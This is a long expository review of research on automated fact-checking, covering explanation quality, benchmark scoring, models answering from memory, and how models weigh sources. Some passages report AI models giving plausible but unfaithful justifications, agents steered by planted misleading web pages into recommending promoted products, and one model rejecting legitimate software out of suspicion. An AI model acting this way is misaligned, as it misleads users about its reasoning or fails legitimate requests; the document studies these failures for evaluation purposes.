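| Actionable | Corrects the claim, shows which part is wrong or points to credible sources that counter it | 0 |
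| Causal | Uses a causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict | 0 |
| Coherent | Fits what the user already knows, or at least the laws of nature | 3 |
| Context-full | Comes with enough context to be understood | 10 |
| Interactive | Lets the user give feedback | 2 |
| Impartial | Is not influenced by bias in the evidence | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Contains little redundant text | 7 |
| Chronological | Reflects when the claim was made and what was known then | 0 |

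The scores show only whether a system's design took account of a criterion, not how well the system met it. Some judgements are also debatable. For example, Kotonya and Toni counted two systems as a step towards impartiality because the systems return database entries instead of sentences, but a database can also be biased.

None of the eight criteria requires an explanation to identify its sources. Pointing to credible sources is only one way to make an explanation actionable, and none of the ten systems did it. They all explained only the verdict, so users could not learn why a system had retrieved one document and not another. One system offered readers' comments on an article as explanations, assuming the commenters were trustworthy. Warren and colleagues object that the criteria reflect what developers think a good explanation is, not what users need.

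Researchers have since worked on some of the missing criteria. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a system designed to give actionable and chronological justifications. On a seven-point measure of actionability, most of its justifications scored between 6 and 7. Most of those that scored below 4 were for true claims, which need no correction, so actionability is mainly useful for false claims.

### Plausible and faithful justifications

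The *Interstellar* example shows why Guo and colleagues consider a bare list of retrieved evidence a weak justification. Eldifrawi and colleagues give three passages for the example, the third of which describes *Interstellar* as a science fiction film from 2014. A list of all three doesn't show that the verdict depends on combining the first two, or that the film's date plays no part. Readers can work this out from three short passages about a film, but much less easily from ten long documents that partly disagree. The list also doesn't show what the system assumed, such as that two pages mentioning a Christopher Nolan refer to the same person.

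A written explanation can fill these gaps, but it may be plausible without being faithful to what the system did. Guo and colleagues report that models trained on FEVER based their predictions largely on telltale words in the claims. Suppose a model has learned to refute any claim containing "never", so it refutes the claim that Nolan never directed a film. A second program then writes that Nolan directed *Interstellar*. This justification is true and convincing but unfaithful, and it hides the fact that the model will also refute true claims containing "never". A faithful justification would have mentioned the word and shown users that the system was unreliable. Faithful justifications also help users see why a verdict is wrong.

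Early systems often highlighted the words to which the model gave the most attention weight. Researchers later found that removing some of these words did not change the prediction, and that some words with low weights were crucial to it. Systems that follow explicit logical rules can show the actual steps behind a verdict, but they work only for claims that fit the entries in a database. Language models can explain almost any verdict in fluent prose, but the explanation may include invented details or describe reasoning that played no part in the verdict.

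The order in which a system produces its verdict and justification also matters. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe systems that decide on a verdict first, then pass it to a separate component that writes the justification. They credit this design with keeping the two consistent. But a component that knows the verdict can write a matching argument whatever the real reason was, so a consistent justification may not be a faithful one. They blur the distinction between consistency and faithfulness by defining coherence as "faithfulness/consistency" between verdict and justification. Other systems produce the justification first by splitting the claim into parts and checking each one. They then derive the verdict from the results, which at least gives the stated reasons a role in the decision.

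Guo and colleagues note that people struggle to tell highly plausible but unfaithful explanations from faithful ones. Readers' ratings therefore cannot establish whether a justification is faithful. Researchers can instead test faithfulness by removing the parts of the input that an explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the verdict changes. Citations can also be plausible but unfaithful, since a linked page may support an answer without having influenced it.

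### What researchers say their systems are for

Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied what researchers say about the intended uses of their fact-checking systems, using the 100 most-cited papers from a list that accompanies the survey by Guo and colleagues. Two of the team read each paper's introduction, and its abstract if the introduction lacked something, and recorded who was supposed to use the system, how, and for what purpose. They developed their labels in a first round and applied the final set in a second. Their agreement on the intended uses was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

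Of the 100 papers, 82 presented their work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56 were vague about how it would do so. The most common kind of vagueness, found in 31 papers, was promising to identify misinformation without saying what would happen to it afterwards. Full automation was an aim in 22 papers, and 18 proposed tools to help professional or citizen journalists write fact-checks. Only about 6 per cent of the intended uses that involved producing justifications came with any mention of who would act on the system's output, and it is hard to judge a justification without knowing who will read it.

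Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that, among papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classification, meaning that the system predicts a label, and 31 per cent included evidence retrieval. Warren and colleagues misquoted this result in 2025, writing that 81 per cent "relied solely on classification". At most 69 per cent can have relied on classification alone, because 31 per cent included retrieval.

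Even with the correct figures, about seven in ten papers proposing to replace fact-checkers did not mention retrieving evidence in the passages Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined. Some may have described it later in the text. Only about two dozen of the 100 papers aimed to replace fact-checkers, so the percentages also come from a small group.

Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, repeated the analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, using a language model to assign the labels. The share of papers aiming at full automation fell from 22 per cent in the earlier study to 7.8 per cent. The share aiming to assist fact-checkers rose from 18 to 27.5 per cent, and the share aiming to generate justifications rose from 9 to 21.6 per cent.

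Some of this change may come from the switch to automatic labelling. When Chamoun and colleagues tested their tool on papers that people had already labelled, the tool and the people agreed on only about 35 per cent of all the labels that either had assigned. They argue that small errors cancel out across many papers, but this holds only if the errors are not biased in one direction, and they also report that the tool sometimes wrongly defaults to one of the vague categories. The earlier sample contained only highly cited papers, so the two groups may have differed anyway. The move away from full automation is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

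### Problems that recur from 2018 to 2026

The reliability of evidence is one of the longest-standing open problems. Thorne and Vlachos raised it in 2018, Guo and colleagues listed it among the main challenges in 2021, and Rahman and colleagues stressed the importance of validated external evidence in 2025. In 2026, *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* included the reliability of evidence in its description of fact-checking.

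Justifications have also remained a problem. In 2018, systems returned selected sentences, whereas journalists combine information into an argument. Kotonya and Toni later called for agreed ways to measure the quality of explanations, and Guo and colleagues called for ways to test their faithfulness. *CAAFC* shows that researchers were still working on how to produce and measure good justifications in 2026.

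Unrealistic test data is another recurring complaint. Claims in FEVER were only eight words long on average, and many datasets consist of claims written for research instead of claims that people had spread. In 2025 Rahman and colleagues still found that most benchmarks either lacked the complexity of real claims or were too narrow. Surveys from 2018, 2021 and 2024 also call for more work on images and video, and both surveys from 2021 report a shortage of data in languages other than English. Nakov and colleagues add that some claims are ambiguous. For example, "The COVID death rate is rising" could refer to deaths in the whole population or only among infected people, and to any period or place.

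Some older statements about what AI cannot do are out of date. In 2021, before today's language models, Nakov and colleagues wrote that checking arbitrary claims required an understanding of the world "that currently eludes AI". But greater ability alone does not solve the problem of source reliability. If a system receives passages without their publishers or dates, as in the windmill example, even a very capable model may have little basis for judging where they came from.

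### How much weight the surveys can bear

Surveys can establish that few systems check their sources, but not whether users would make better decisions if more systems did. The surveys are also not fully independent. Andreas Vlachos co-wrote the 2014 paper that defined the task, the 2018 and 2021 surveys, the study of intended uses and its automated repeat. Michael Schlichtkrull co-wrote the 2021 survey, the study of intended uses and the repeat. Although each project examined new material, a warning about trusted sources that appears in two of them is weaker evidence than if it came from two separate groups.

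The choice of topics also affects how reviews compare. Rahman and colleagues rated their own review and four earlier ones on five topics they had chosen themselves, and only their own covered all five. The topics did not include how to judge a source's reliability. Their total of 14,685 search results is also inflated, because they had to search one database separately for each keyword and counted some articles several times.

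Surveys can also pass on mistakes about where ideas came from. Eldifrawi and colleagues credit most of the criteria for good explanations to a 2018 report by Graves, whereas Kotonya and Toni say they took these criteria from Sokol and Flach. The reference list of *SoK* names Schlichtkrull as the first author of *Show Me the Work*, which Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein wrote. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a more serious case, in which researchers had cited a 2011 paper as evidence that fully automated fact-checking is effective, although the paper had only suggested that such a task might be relevant.

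## How well systems find evidence and reach verdicts on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test claims with an answer key, which lets researchers compare systems on the same task. In fact-checking, the key normally gives a verdict for each claim and the evidence that people used to reach it. A system can score well without relying on the evidence, because a language model may have memorized the claim from its training data, and even a simple program can sometimes predict the verdict from the claim's wording. Several recent studies measured how often this happens by testing systems without the evidence.

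### How AVeriTeC scores evidence

FEVER, a 2018 benchmark based on Wikipedia, has a score that counts a verdict only if the system also finds the right evidence. AVeriTeC applies the same idea to real claims and the open web. It began with 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues added 1,215 newer ones for a public competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024).

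The evidence in AVeriTeC consists of questions and answers. One annotator reads a published fact-check and rewrites its main claim so that it makes sense on its own. A second writes questions about the claim, answers them using the fact-check and the web, and chooses a verdict. A third sees only the questions and answers and chooses a verdict. If the two verdicts differ, the team repeats both steps with new annotators, and it drops the claim if the verdicts still differ.

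One claim in AVeriTeC, by US congressman Morgan Griffith, is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The reference evidence shows that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million tonnes in 2017, then rose again in 2018. AVeriTeC labels the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Its other three labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

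To score a system on this claim, the 2024 competition compared its questions and answers with the reference ones using METEOR, a measure of how far two texts share the same words. Suppose a system submits two answers, with these METEOR scores:

| Submitted answer | Reference: 2007 level | Reference: 2017 level | Reference: 2018 rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2007 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The rise in 2018 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

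The scoring program pairs each submitted answer with a different reference answer to get the highest possible total, here 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85. It then divides that total by the three reference answers, which gives 0.28. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so a correct verdict earns the point. Without the second answer, the evidence would score only 0.17, and even a correct verdict would earn no point. A system's overall result is the share of claims on which it earns the point.

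Counting shared words is a crude way to judge evidence. A system that correctly reported a 12 per cent fall between 2007 and 2017 might score poorly because it shared too few words with the reference sentence, while one that copied that sentence with the wrong number would score almost full marks. Teams also had to submit a web address for each answer, but the formula doesn't use it, so the same words earn the same score whether they come from a government agency or an anonymous forum.

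### The competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the competition's organisers gave every team an average of 955 web documents for each claim, so that teams would not have to pay for a search engine. Quora, where anyone can answer a question, was the third most common site among these documents. Of the 21 entries, 18 beat the organisers' baseline system, which scored 11 per cent. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, scored 63 per cent and the runner-up, HUMANE, scored 57 per cent.

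AIC CTU won in 2025, when the organisers allowed only open models that could run on one modest graphics processor and check a claim within a minute. The organisers also replaced METEOR with a language model that judges whether the submitted evidence matches the reference evidence. This model can count a paraphrase as a match and detect a wrong number, so the new scores measure something different from the old ones.

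In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) used the older METEOR measure to score the evidence found by AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, which they list as the runner-up. AIC CTU scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22, although SANCTUARY's verdicts were more accurate, at 71 per cent against 61. The 0.54 isn't comparable with TUDA_MAI's 63 per cent either, because Usmanova and colleagues seem to have counted claims with adequate evidence whether or not the verdict was right. SANCTUARY's score on another dataset is higher than its verdict accuracy there, which couldn't happen if only claims with correct verdicts counted. Even so, SANCTUARY's results show that a system can be much better at reaching verdicts than at finding evidence, since it was right about 71 per cent of the claims but matched the reference evidence for at most 22 per cent.

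The 2026 competition, AVerImaTeC, moved to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,297 such claims, 352 of them in the test set. Checking them often means finding where a picture first appeared, and the original fact-checkers had used reverse image search for two-thirds of the test claims. HUMANE won with 54.6 per cent, against a baseline of 11.4. Its system, described in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), used several vision-language models to analyse the evidence, write questions and answers, and choose the verdict. The third-placed system, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026), used a single model call for each claim and one image search for each picture.

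About 78 per cent of the claims in the AVerImaTeC test set are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get about 78 per cent of the verdicts right. Under the competition's evidence condition, that program would score zero because it provides no evidence. But the condition isn't very demanding. The evidence must cover at least 30 per cent of the reference items, so for a claim with three items, finding one is enough. If the emissions claim had been judged under this rule, a system could have passed with the 2007 figure alone, which isn't enough to tell whether emissions fell.

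### From search queries to a verdict

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a five-stage system that uses Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. One of the paper's demonstration claims is "Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War."

The model plans the search and writes queries that cover different parts of the claim. The system sends these to Google and, in the public demonstration, keeps the top three results. The model then reads each page separately, summarises what is relevant to the claim and discards pages that don't help. Next, it combines the summaries into one analysis of the evidence for and against the claim. If it decides that something is missing, it writes another query and the system searches again. Finally, the model chooses a verdict based on this analysis and writes an explanation.

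Users can download a report of every stage and trace the verdict back to the web pages. But the model bases its verdict on an analysis of summaries, so an error in a summary can carry through to the verdict even when the link leads to a genuine, relevant page.

ClaimCheck gave the right verdict for 76.4 per cent of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, searching only pages published before each claim. Qwen3-4B without any evidence was right for 52 per cent, which is worse than always answering "refuted" (61 per cent), so retrieval made a large difference. The 76.4 per cent counts only verdicts and does not measure whether the evidence was good enough. On verdicts alone, the system behind TUDA_MAI's 63 per cent scored 72.4 per cent.

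A version with a model eight times larger did no better, scoring 76 per cent on a sample of 100 claims. Switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning cut accuracy on those claims from 75 to 54 per cent. Putta and colleagues conclude that good retrieval and careful design matter more than model size. However, they had written their instructions for this family of models, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which is from a different family, scored only 67 per cent.

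### Right answers without any evidence

A claim-only baseline is a program that predicts a verdict from the claim alone. Usmanova and colleagues trained one, a simple statistical classifier, on the words of the claims in four datasets. Because it has no access to evidence or knowledge of the world, any success must come from patterns in the claims' wording.

On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about climate change, this classifier was right 60 per cent of the time. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, which searched a collection of 394,000 scientific abstracts, scored 40 and 37 per cent. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on ClimateCheck claims and the other two had not. On AVeriTeC it scored 55 per cent, less than it would have scored by always answering "refuted". Still, the ClimateCheck result shows that a system can score respectably on some benchmarks without doing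 any fact-checking.

Large language models can also draw on memory. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a leading commercial model from 2026, with the same instructions but different evidence. In one version, the model could request a second search when it was uncertain.

| Evidence given to the model | AVeriTeC, 63 claims (% correct) | ClimateCheck, 55 claims (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
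| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Results of one search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Results of one or two searches | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Reference evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

The researchers conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, since the model scored 49 points higher on AVeriTeC with the reference evidence than with search results. But their search method only matched words and returned three passages, so a modern search tool might narrow the gap considerably.

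The first and last rows are more relevant to the question of memory. The reference evidence improved the model's AVeriTeC score by only six points, or four claims out of 63. The model didn't need the evidence for most of these claims, and a benchmark on which it already scores 81 per cent from memory is a poor test of how well it uses evidence. The low score with search results may even reflect good behaviour. If the model finds nothing relevant in three poor passages and answers "not enough evidence", it is following its instructions, but the answer key marks it wrong.

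Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* that the value of evidence varies greatly between datasets. They tested five open models on claims that were either supported or refuted. On FEVEROUS, a Wikipedia dataset, the best model overall, Qwen3-32B, got 64 per cent of claims right without evidence and 82 per cent with it. On ClimateFEVER, a dataset of climate claims, its accuracy rose only from 82 to 85 per cent. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 72 per cent of the ClimateFEVER claims had the same label, so giving every claim that label would have scored only about 10 points below the model without evidence.

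Evidence can also make verdicts worse. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested four models on 84 false health claims that each cite a real scientific study and misrepresent it. All four models rejected more of the claims when they had no evidence. GPT-5 called 85 per cent of them incorrect without the study, but only 75 per cent with the full text and detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 called 77 per cent incorrect without the study and at most 48 per cent with it.

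One explanation is that a real study on the right topic makes the claim look supported. Another is that the models have memorised the published reviews of these claims or tend to reject health claims in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it includes no true claims, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100 per cent.

### Taking the cited evidence away

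Withholding all evidence shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses evidence when it has some. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences it relied on, deleted those sentences from the document, and asked again. They did this four times.

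One example is the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which the first sentence of the document supports. If that sentence is removed, a model that relies on the document should answer "not enough information". Instead, a model may keep its verdict and cite another sentence that doesn't support it.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, kept 56 per cent of its original accuracy on FEVER after the first deletion and 32 per cent after the fourth. GPT-4o-mini kept 45 and 22 per cent. Some of the accuracy that remains after the first deletion may be legitimate, because a document can contain a second sentence that supports the claim. The figures after four deletions are therefore better evidence that the models relied on memory.

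Deng and colleagues trained a model in the usual way, on claims paired with the correct evidence. It gave the right verdict for 96 per cent of the FEVER claims, and for 94 per cent it also cited a correct sentence, an excellent result by FEVER's own standard. Yet it kept 89 per cent of its accuracy after the researchers deleted the sentences it had cited, and that figure hardly changed over three more rounds of deletion. The model rarely needed the evidence it cited, so a reader who checked the citations and found that they supported the verdict could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had based its verdict on them.

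Deng and colleagues then trained a model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it. When the evidence was missing, the correct answer was "not enough information". This model was almost as accurate on FEVER, at 95.7 per cent, and kept less than 1 per cent of its accuracy after the first deletion. It did similarly well on three datasets it had not trained on, but on Climate-FEVER it got 75 per cent of the claims right, against 84 per cent for the model with ordinary training. The nine-point gap may come from claims that the ordinary model judged from memory. If so, developers who want verdicts to depend on evidence have to accept lower scores on some benchmarks.

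In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other claims on similar topics. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and a larger one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the benchmark's answers (27 of 43 and 17 of 21). Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance, so these answers did not necessarily all come from the models' memory.

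These figures, 14 and 7 per cent of claims, are much lower than the accuracy models retained in the first test by Deng and colleagues. The models, claims and instructions differed, so the two studies don't give a single rate at which language models ignore evidence. Both studies show that a correct verdict with a relevant citation is weak proof that the model used the source.

### Reading evidence that is already there

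A model given the right evidence still has to find it in the text and judge whether it is enough. Bernardelle and colleagues tested the first step by placing evidence inside the Wikipedia article about llamas. They kept the evidence the same and varied the amount of irrelevant text around it from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer and was lowest when the evidence was in the middle.

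For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, the position of the evidence mattered enough to cancel out the benefit of having it. On FEVEROUS, the model scored 62 per cent without evidence, between 67 and 76 per cent with the evidence at the end of the text, and between 52 and 63 per cent with it in the middle. Qwen3-32B scored higher on average with evidence than with the claim alone, wherever the evidence was placed. A system that gives the model ten long documents can therefore do worse than one that gives it a single good paragraph, and users could not detect this problem from a list of the retrieved sources.

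Pavlíček and colleagues tested how well models reach verdicts when they are given the evidence. For each claim, a model received the reference answers mixed with answers written for other claims, then chose one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts. The 9-billion-parameter model was right on about 186 of the 300 claims, while the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only about 156.

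The larger model lost points because it was stricter about what counts as enough evidence. One claim says that two named men were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the prison sentences but doesn't name the men. The smaller model answered "supported", which matches the benchmark's answer key. The larger one answered "not enough information" because nothing linked the names to the event. Many careful readers would agree with the larger model. The researchers had also developed their instructions on the smaller model, so the result doesn't show that larger models are worse at reading evidence. When the larger model gave a definite verdict, it was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the smaller one.

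They also divided the work into roles. Two model calls quote passages for or against the claim, and ordinary code checks that the quotations are real. Another model call, the auditor, then reads each quotation without being told what the quotation is supposed to show, and the code works out a verdict from the auditor's readings. Used alone with the 9-billion-parameter model, this procedure gave no verdict on almost half the claims, so it was right about only 164. Letting it overrule the single model whenever it reached a verdict raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 195. Asking the model five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 with about the same amount of computation.

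Unlike the majority vote, the roles leave a record of quotations, but a real quotation can be irrelevant. In the test with unrelated passages, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The auditor accepted a mention of "a prank website called React 365", from a passage about a different story, as proof that the claim was false.

Using an auditor from a different developer did not help either. The 27-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemma 4 were both wrong about 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two independent sources.

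Ghafoor and colleagues split each model's explanations into the study's context, its findings, the mismatch with the claim and the type of error, such as a hasty generalisation. They then compared these lines of reasoning with reviews by scientists. Only 19 per cent of GPT-5's matched the experts', compared with 12 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Most of the others were still acceptable, meaning that the study supported them and they were enough to justify the verdict. Depending on the model, 80 to 87 per cent of the lines of reasoning either matched the experts' or were acceptable.

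The 80 to 87 per cent figure is probably less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 extracted the reasoning, and the three models under test also served as judges. One author checked whether the study supported each part, knowing which model had written it, and a second check by the same person raised the share for Qwen3-32B from 50 to 81 per cent. The method tests whether an explanation is valid, but not whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. A model could remember that a claim is false and then find a valid reason in the study.

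### Leaked fact-checks and missing counter-evidence

A benchmark of real claims takes its verdicts from published fact-checks, which are usually on the web. If a system finds one during the test, it can copy the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discovered that the document store for the 2024 competition contained the fact-checkers' own articles about some claims in the second half of the dataset. They released a corrected store and opened a new scoring page for it, but the published ranking comes from the original competition.

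The 2026 organisers excluded fact-checking sites and limited the search to pages published before the claim. ClaimCheck's developers applied a similar date limit, but could not do so for GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool, which scored 74.6 per cent and often retrieved the articles from which AVeriTeC took its verdicts. Date limits depend on accurate page dates, and they do not stop a model from using articles it saw in training.

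The document stores also help systems because the organisers built them to contain good evidence. They ran searches based on the reference questions and answers, and added the pages that the annotators had used. For a new claim, nobody has worked out the right questions in advance, and the answer may not be anywhere on the web.

Glockner and colleagues described this last problem in 2022 and called it missing counter-evidence. Suppose someone invents a story that a minister secretly met an arms dealer yesterday. Nobody has written that the meeting didn't happen, because nobody had a reason to before the story appeared. A journalist can call the minister's office, check the diary and publish the result, and that article is then the first evidence against the claim. A benchmark that includes the article tests whether a system can copy the journalist's finding. If the benchmark leaves the article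 out but keeps the verdict "refuted", the system has to reach a conclusion that the remaining evidence cannot support.

AVeriTeC requires all evidence to have been available before the claim was made. It eventually drops a claim if a new annotator, who sees only the questions and answers, does not reach the same verdict. These rules make the benchmark fairer, but they also remove some of the claims that are hardest to check in practice. For the new test set, Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 2,000 fact-checks and ended with 1,215 claims. Journalists had consulted experts on 38 per cent of the remaining claims, so much of the original work went beyond searching for documents.

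Missing counter-evidence affects some claims much more than others. The evidence against the windmill meme was older than the meme, so a good search could have found it the day the meme appeared. Evidence against old myths, misquotations and misused statistics is also often available when the claim appears, but evidence against invented events usually is not.

### What a score says about new claims

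A benchmark score can overstate how well a system checks new claims, because the model may remember some of the benchmark's answers. Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on a benchmark of 100 claims by remembering the answers to 50 and working out 30 of the other 50 from evidence. It would be right on only 60 per cent of new claims. The benchmark score alone cannot distinguish it from a system that works out all 80 answers from evidence.

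Newer test claims are less likely to have been fact-checked in a model's training data, but only for a while. AVeriTeC's claims end in August 2023 and AVerImaTeC's in March 2025, so more recent training data may include fact-checks of all of them. Ghafoor and colleagues tried ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, and their three main models still rejected most of them. Ten claims are too few to show that the models judge new claims reliably, and because all ten were false, a model that rejected every claim would have got a perfect score.

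A benchmark score is also a poor guide to accuracy on other topics. SANCTUARY correctly judged 70 per cent of expert-written biomedical claims but 37 per cent of social media claims about the climate, so neither figure predicts how it would do on claims about an election. Small differences between systems mean little. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 errors, and both judged that 38 per cent were mistakes in the answer key or open to debate. The researchers advise ignoring gaps of less than about five points.

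Benchmark results are most useful for predicting how a system will handle new claims when its developers also report its scores with no evidence and with the passages it cites deleted. A newsroom choosing a system should give more weight to a modest score that drops sharply without the evidence than to a higher score that barely changes.

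## How well models judge sources and trace claims to their origin

Benchmarks such as AVeriTeC give a system the same credit for a piece of evidence regardless of who published it. On the open web, a system also has to judge how reliable a publisher is and notice when several pages draw on the same origin. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks since 2024. Some newer models are far better than older ones at noticing a shared origin, but models have improved only slightly at describing who runs a news site and how reliable it is.

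### What sways a model when sources disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models answer when web pages contradict each other. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and matched each with real paragraphs that answered yes or no. A model read one paragraph from each side and answered using only those two. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

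The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what raised the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. Adding scientific references did not, and several other changes that make a text more convincing to people had no effect or lowered it. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The test also left out web addresses and publication dates, so it could not show whether a text's publisher affected the models' choices.

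In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of sources on which of two conflicting facts a model favours. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that described the same invented person, building or organisation but disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. Both values were equally plausible, and no model could recall the answer because the subject did not exist. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each value, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. If the probability of one value rose from 50 to 62 per cent, for example, the effect of the sources was 12 percentage points.

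When one table had a source and the other had none, all 13 models shifted towards the one with a source. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. That ranking is a sensible starting point, but the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Popularity can be a poor guide to accuracy, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust project found.

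Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models have preferences among real publishers too. They showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently chose some outlets over others, and telling them to disregard the source made little difference. Some preferences made sense. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health papers and 19 per cent for computer vision papers.

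Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when the researchers used its usual name, but in only 53 per cent when they used its handle on the social network X. A system that records a publisher sometimes by name and sometimes by handle may therefore weigh the same source differently from one claim to the next.

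Both experiments show that a source's name changes what models choose. Because neither had a correct answer, they don't show whether the name makes the choice more accurate.

### Repetition and apparent agreement

Schuster and colleagues also presented conflicting versions from a government agency and from social media users, the most and least favoured types of source, and varied how often the users' version appeared.

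| How the users' version appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
| In one table that named two users | 6 points |

Under Bayes' rule, a second independent user adds evidence whatever the page layout, and repetition by the same user adds none. But printing one user's table twice made all the models favour that user over the government agency, while naming two users above a single table had little effect.

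Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better on the one small model the researchers tried. When government information conflicted with repeated information from no named source, the training cut the effect of repetition from 46 points to under 10 and kept about 72 per cent of the model's original preference for the government. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in their experiment, where the copies were identical. Copies on the web often differ in wording.

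Repeated evidence can sway models even when it is reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Depending on the model, distinct documents changed 63 to 68 per cent of answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70 to 77 per cent. However, when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2).

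Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had mattered most to its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to find out which actually had. The model's choice matched the removal test on only 26 per cent of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, a random choice would have matched about 11 per cent. A system that asks a model to list its most important source first will therefore often show readers the wrong one, even if every link works.

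Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) got a different result on repetition in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They placed misleading pages among real search results and measured how often a model's final answer recommended the product or service the pages promoted. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4 per cent across 13 models. The rate rose with the number of distinct sources, but repeating one source made no difference.

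Several things could explain the contrast. The models were newer, saw web addresses and page titles, and could search again before answering, whereas those in the test by Schuster and colleagues had to pick an answer at once. But resisting plain repetition helps little when one party is behind all the seemingly separate sources, as was the case here. A low rate can also come from general suspicion. In a side test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate piece of software in eight of ten cases that involved no manipulation.

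### Background checks on publishers

Historians and journalists practise source criticism by asking who produced a document, who paid for it and how reliable its author has been. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed that software should collect this information and give it to the model along with the document. A media background check is a short text about a publisher that covers details such as its owner, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks.

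A language model first drafts a background check on the publisher from memory. The system then sends seven prepared queries to Google and collects the top 30 results for each. A smaller model searches each result for the answer to a fixed question, such as how the publisher is funded, and the language model adds these answers to its draft one by one. The model answering the user's question then receives the finished check along with the publisher's document.

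One of the paper's examples is Natural News, a website known for pseudoscience. Without a search, GPT-3.5 generated a description that included the founder's name and the site's conspiracy theories. With a search, the description also included the fact that Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org had flagged the site for false information. Both descriptions listed sales of health supplements and other products as the site's main source of income, but the volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news outlets, had written that advertising funded it.

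Schlichtkrull used 6,709 of the volunteers' reviews as a standard and measured how many of the facts in them the generated checks reproduced. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7 per cent without a search and 26.1 per cent with one. The scoring program is imperfect, since it gives the volunteers' reviews only 84 per cent when it compares them with themselves, but the models scored far below that.

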